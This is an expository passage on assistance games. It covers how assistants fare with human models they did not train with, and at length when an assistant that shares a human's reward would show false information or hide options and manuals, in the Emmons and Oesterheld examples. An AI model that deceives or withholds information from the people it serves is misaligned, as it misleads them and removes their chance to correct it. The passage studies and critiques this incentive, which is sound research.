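The bandit results also suggest one difficulty with inferring human values from a huge record of behavior, the plan that the post-mortem mentioned earlier criticizes. Such a record includes many people who had not yet found out what they liked.

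### Assistants paired with humans they did not train with

Designers can check how much an assistant depends on its human model by training it with one model and testing it with another. In the Minecraft building game, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of their eight human models, then paired every assistant with all eight for 100 episodes each.

In most pairings, the assistant reduced the number of actions the human model took without reducing the share of the house completed. Assistants trained with piKL models, which combine imitation with planning, did best on both measures. Assistants trained with the two reward-based models did worst, which Laidlaw and colleagues take as evidence against modeling people as rational or Boltzmann-rational. An assistant trained with one of these models probably learned to draw the wrong conclusions from the order in which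 people place blocks.

The results also fit Milli and Dragan's point about prediction. The cloned models predicted people's actions slightly better than the piKL models, but the piKL models produced better assistants. This is probably in part because assistants trained with the slower cloned models had less experience with a human who builds steadily.

The test is easier than it looks, because six of the eight human models learned from recordings of the same five people. An assistant that does well with all six can handle different ways of modeling those five, but it might still do badly with other players. Laidlaw and colleagues tested only one of the eight assistants with real people, so there is no direct evidence that the ranking of human models holds outside the simulations.

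Another option is to use no human model at all. In *self-play*, an agent practices with copies of itself to find a good pair of policies. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested such agents in a game based on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game. The agents did very well with copies of themselves. When paired with a model of human play trained on recordings, they did significantly worse than agents trained to work with that model. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly. The researchers also tried a planning method, for which knowing about humans helped only if the planner had the exact model of the human it was playing with.

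That study is seven years old, and its agents were small by current standards, but the AssistanceZero tests support a similar conclusion for models that learn from reward alone. More recent work tries to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners by varying their training. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) examines how to choose the situations an agent practices in. Choosing them by the players' reward led to better coordination than choosing them by regret in all five test layouts. The partner in these tests was a program standing in for a person. Since the advantage in the 2019 study shrank when real people replaced the human model, these improvements may also shrink with real people.

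### When the model gives the assistant a reason to hide things

In the cases so far, a wrong model leads the assistant to misunderstand people. A human model can also give the assistant a reason to control what people see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, by Scott Emmons, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, examines when an assistant would interfere with the human's observations even though it shares the human's reward exactly. An action counts as interference if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human more information.

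**A human who considers only the immediate outcome.** In one example, a person chooses between two computers for a job, and the assistant later has to choose one for them. Some computers are built around graphics chips and others around ordinary processors made by AMD or Intel. The person cares a lot about the type of chip and a little about the brand, but the assistant doesn't know either preference.

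Suppose both computers on offer have ordinary processors. The person picks their favorite brand, which earns 1. The assistant learns nothing about whether they want graphics chips, so its later choice has even odds of being right and earns 5 on average, out of a possible 10. The expected total is 6. If the assistant instead makes one of the computers look as if it had graphics chips, the person's choice reveals this more important preference. They get their favorite brand only half of the time, which earns 0.5 on average, but the assistant's later choice earns 10. The expected total is 10.5, so the assistant does best by showing this person false information.

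This incentive comes from the assumption that the person will never use a choice to send a message. If the person were willing to pick the left computer to mean "graphics chips", the pair could also earn 10.5 without interference, though the two would have to agree on the code first. If the person can tell the assistant what they want, the total rises to 11, because they also get the brand they prefer. Asking a question is therefore better than interfering as long as asking lowers the total by less than 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the human and the assistant can exchange messages freely, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference, even if the human takes everything at face value. They add that messages take time and effort in practice, and that an assistant with many decisions to make can't ask about each one.

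If a designer leaves the option to answer questions out of the human model, the assistant has a reason to deceive people who would gladly have answered.

In another example, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses between two options for a computer command. The better option is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. The assistant can show the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which option is better. With the summary, the person expects the better option to be worth 4.

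Under the Boltzmann rule with reliability $K$, a person who sees a difference of $d$ chooses correctly with probability $1/(1 + e^{-Kd})$. At $K = 1$, someone who reads that the difference is 7 is almost never wrong, but someone who reads that it is 1 chooses wrongly 27% of the time. With the summary, the person always acts as if the difference were 4 and is wrong less than 2% of the time. The expected rewards are

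$$\tfrac12 \times 7 \times 0.9991 + \tfrac12 \times 0.731 = 3.86 \quad\text{and}\quad 4 \times 0.982 = 3.93,$$

so the assistant should hide the manual. The result depends on how reliable the person is:

| Reliability $K$ | Full manual | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.41 | 3.07 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 4.00 |

The summary is better when $K$ is above about 0.77, but never by more than 0.09. If the designer assumes $K$ is 1 and the person's real $K$ is 0.3, hiding the manual loses 0.33. An error in one parameter can thus lose several times what the interference was supposed to gain.

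Letting the players exchange messages does not remove this incentive, because neither player knows anything that the other could not see. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every value of $K$ there is a game of this kind in which the assistant interferes. The incentive disappears if the human responds optimally, because more information then never hurts.

The example probably does not describe real people. Emmons and colleagues motivate it by saying that a long manual is easier to misread than a summary, which is plausible, but the manual's length does not appear in the calculation. The person in the model makes more mistakes only because they learn from the manual that the choice matters less. A real person who has read that the first option is slightly better would probably just choose it.

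Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which a human chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1. The human can see the first number for every product, the assistant can see the second number for only two, and the assistant can hide any product from the human. If the human chooses almost at random, the assistant does best by hiding four products, which makes the choice for the human. If the human is more reliable, the assistant should hide fewer, because hiding a product also wastes what the human knows about it. An assistant with no information of its own should hide nothing.

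A person who chooses at random among all five products gets a value of 1 on average, which rises to 1.21 if the assistant shows only the product it considers best. A person who always picks the best product they can see would get 1.33 if the assistant hid nothing, so treating this person as a random chooser lowers their reward by at least 0.12. It also keeps the assistant from discovering its mistake, because someone with only one product to choose from cannot show that they choose well. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they hide information and let users override that choice.
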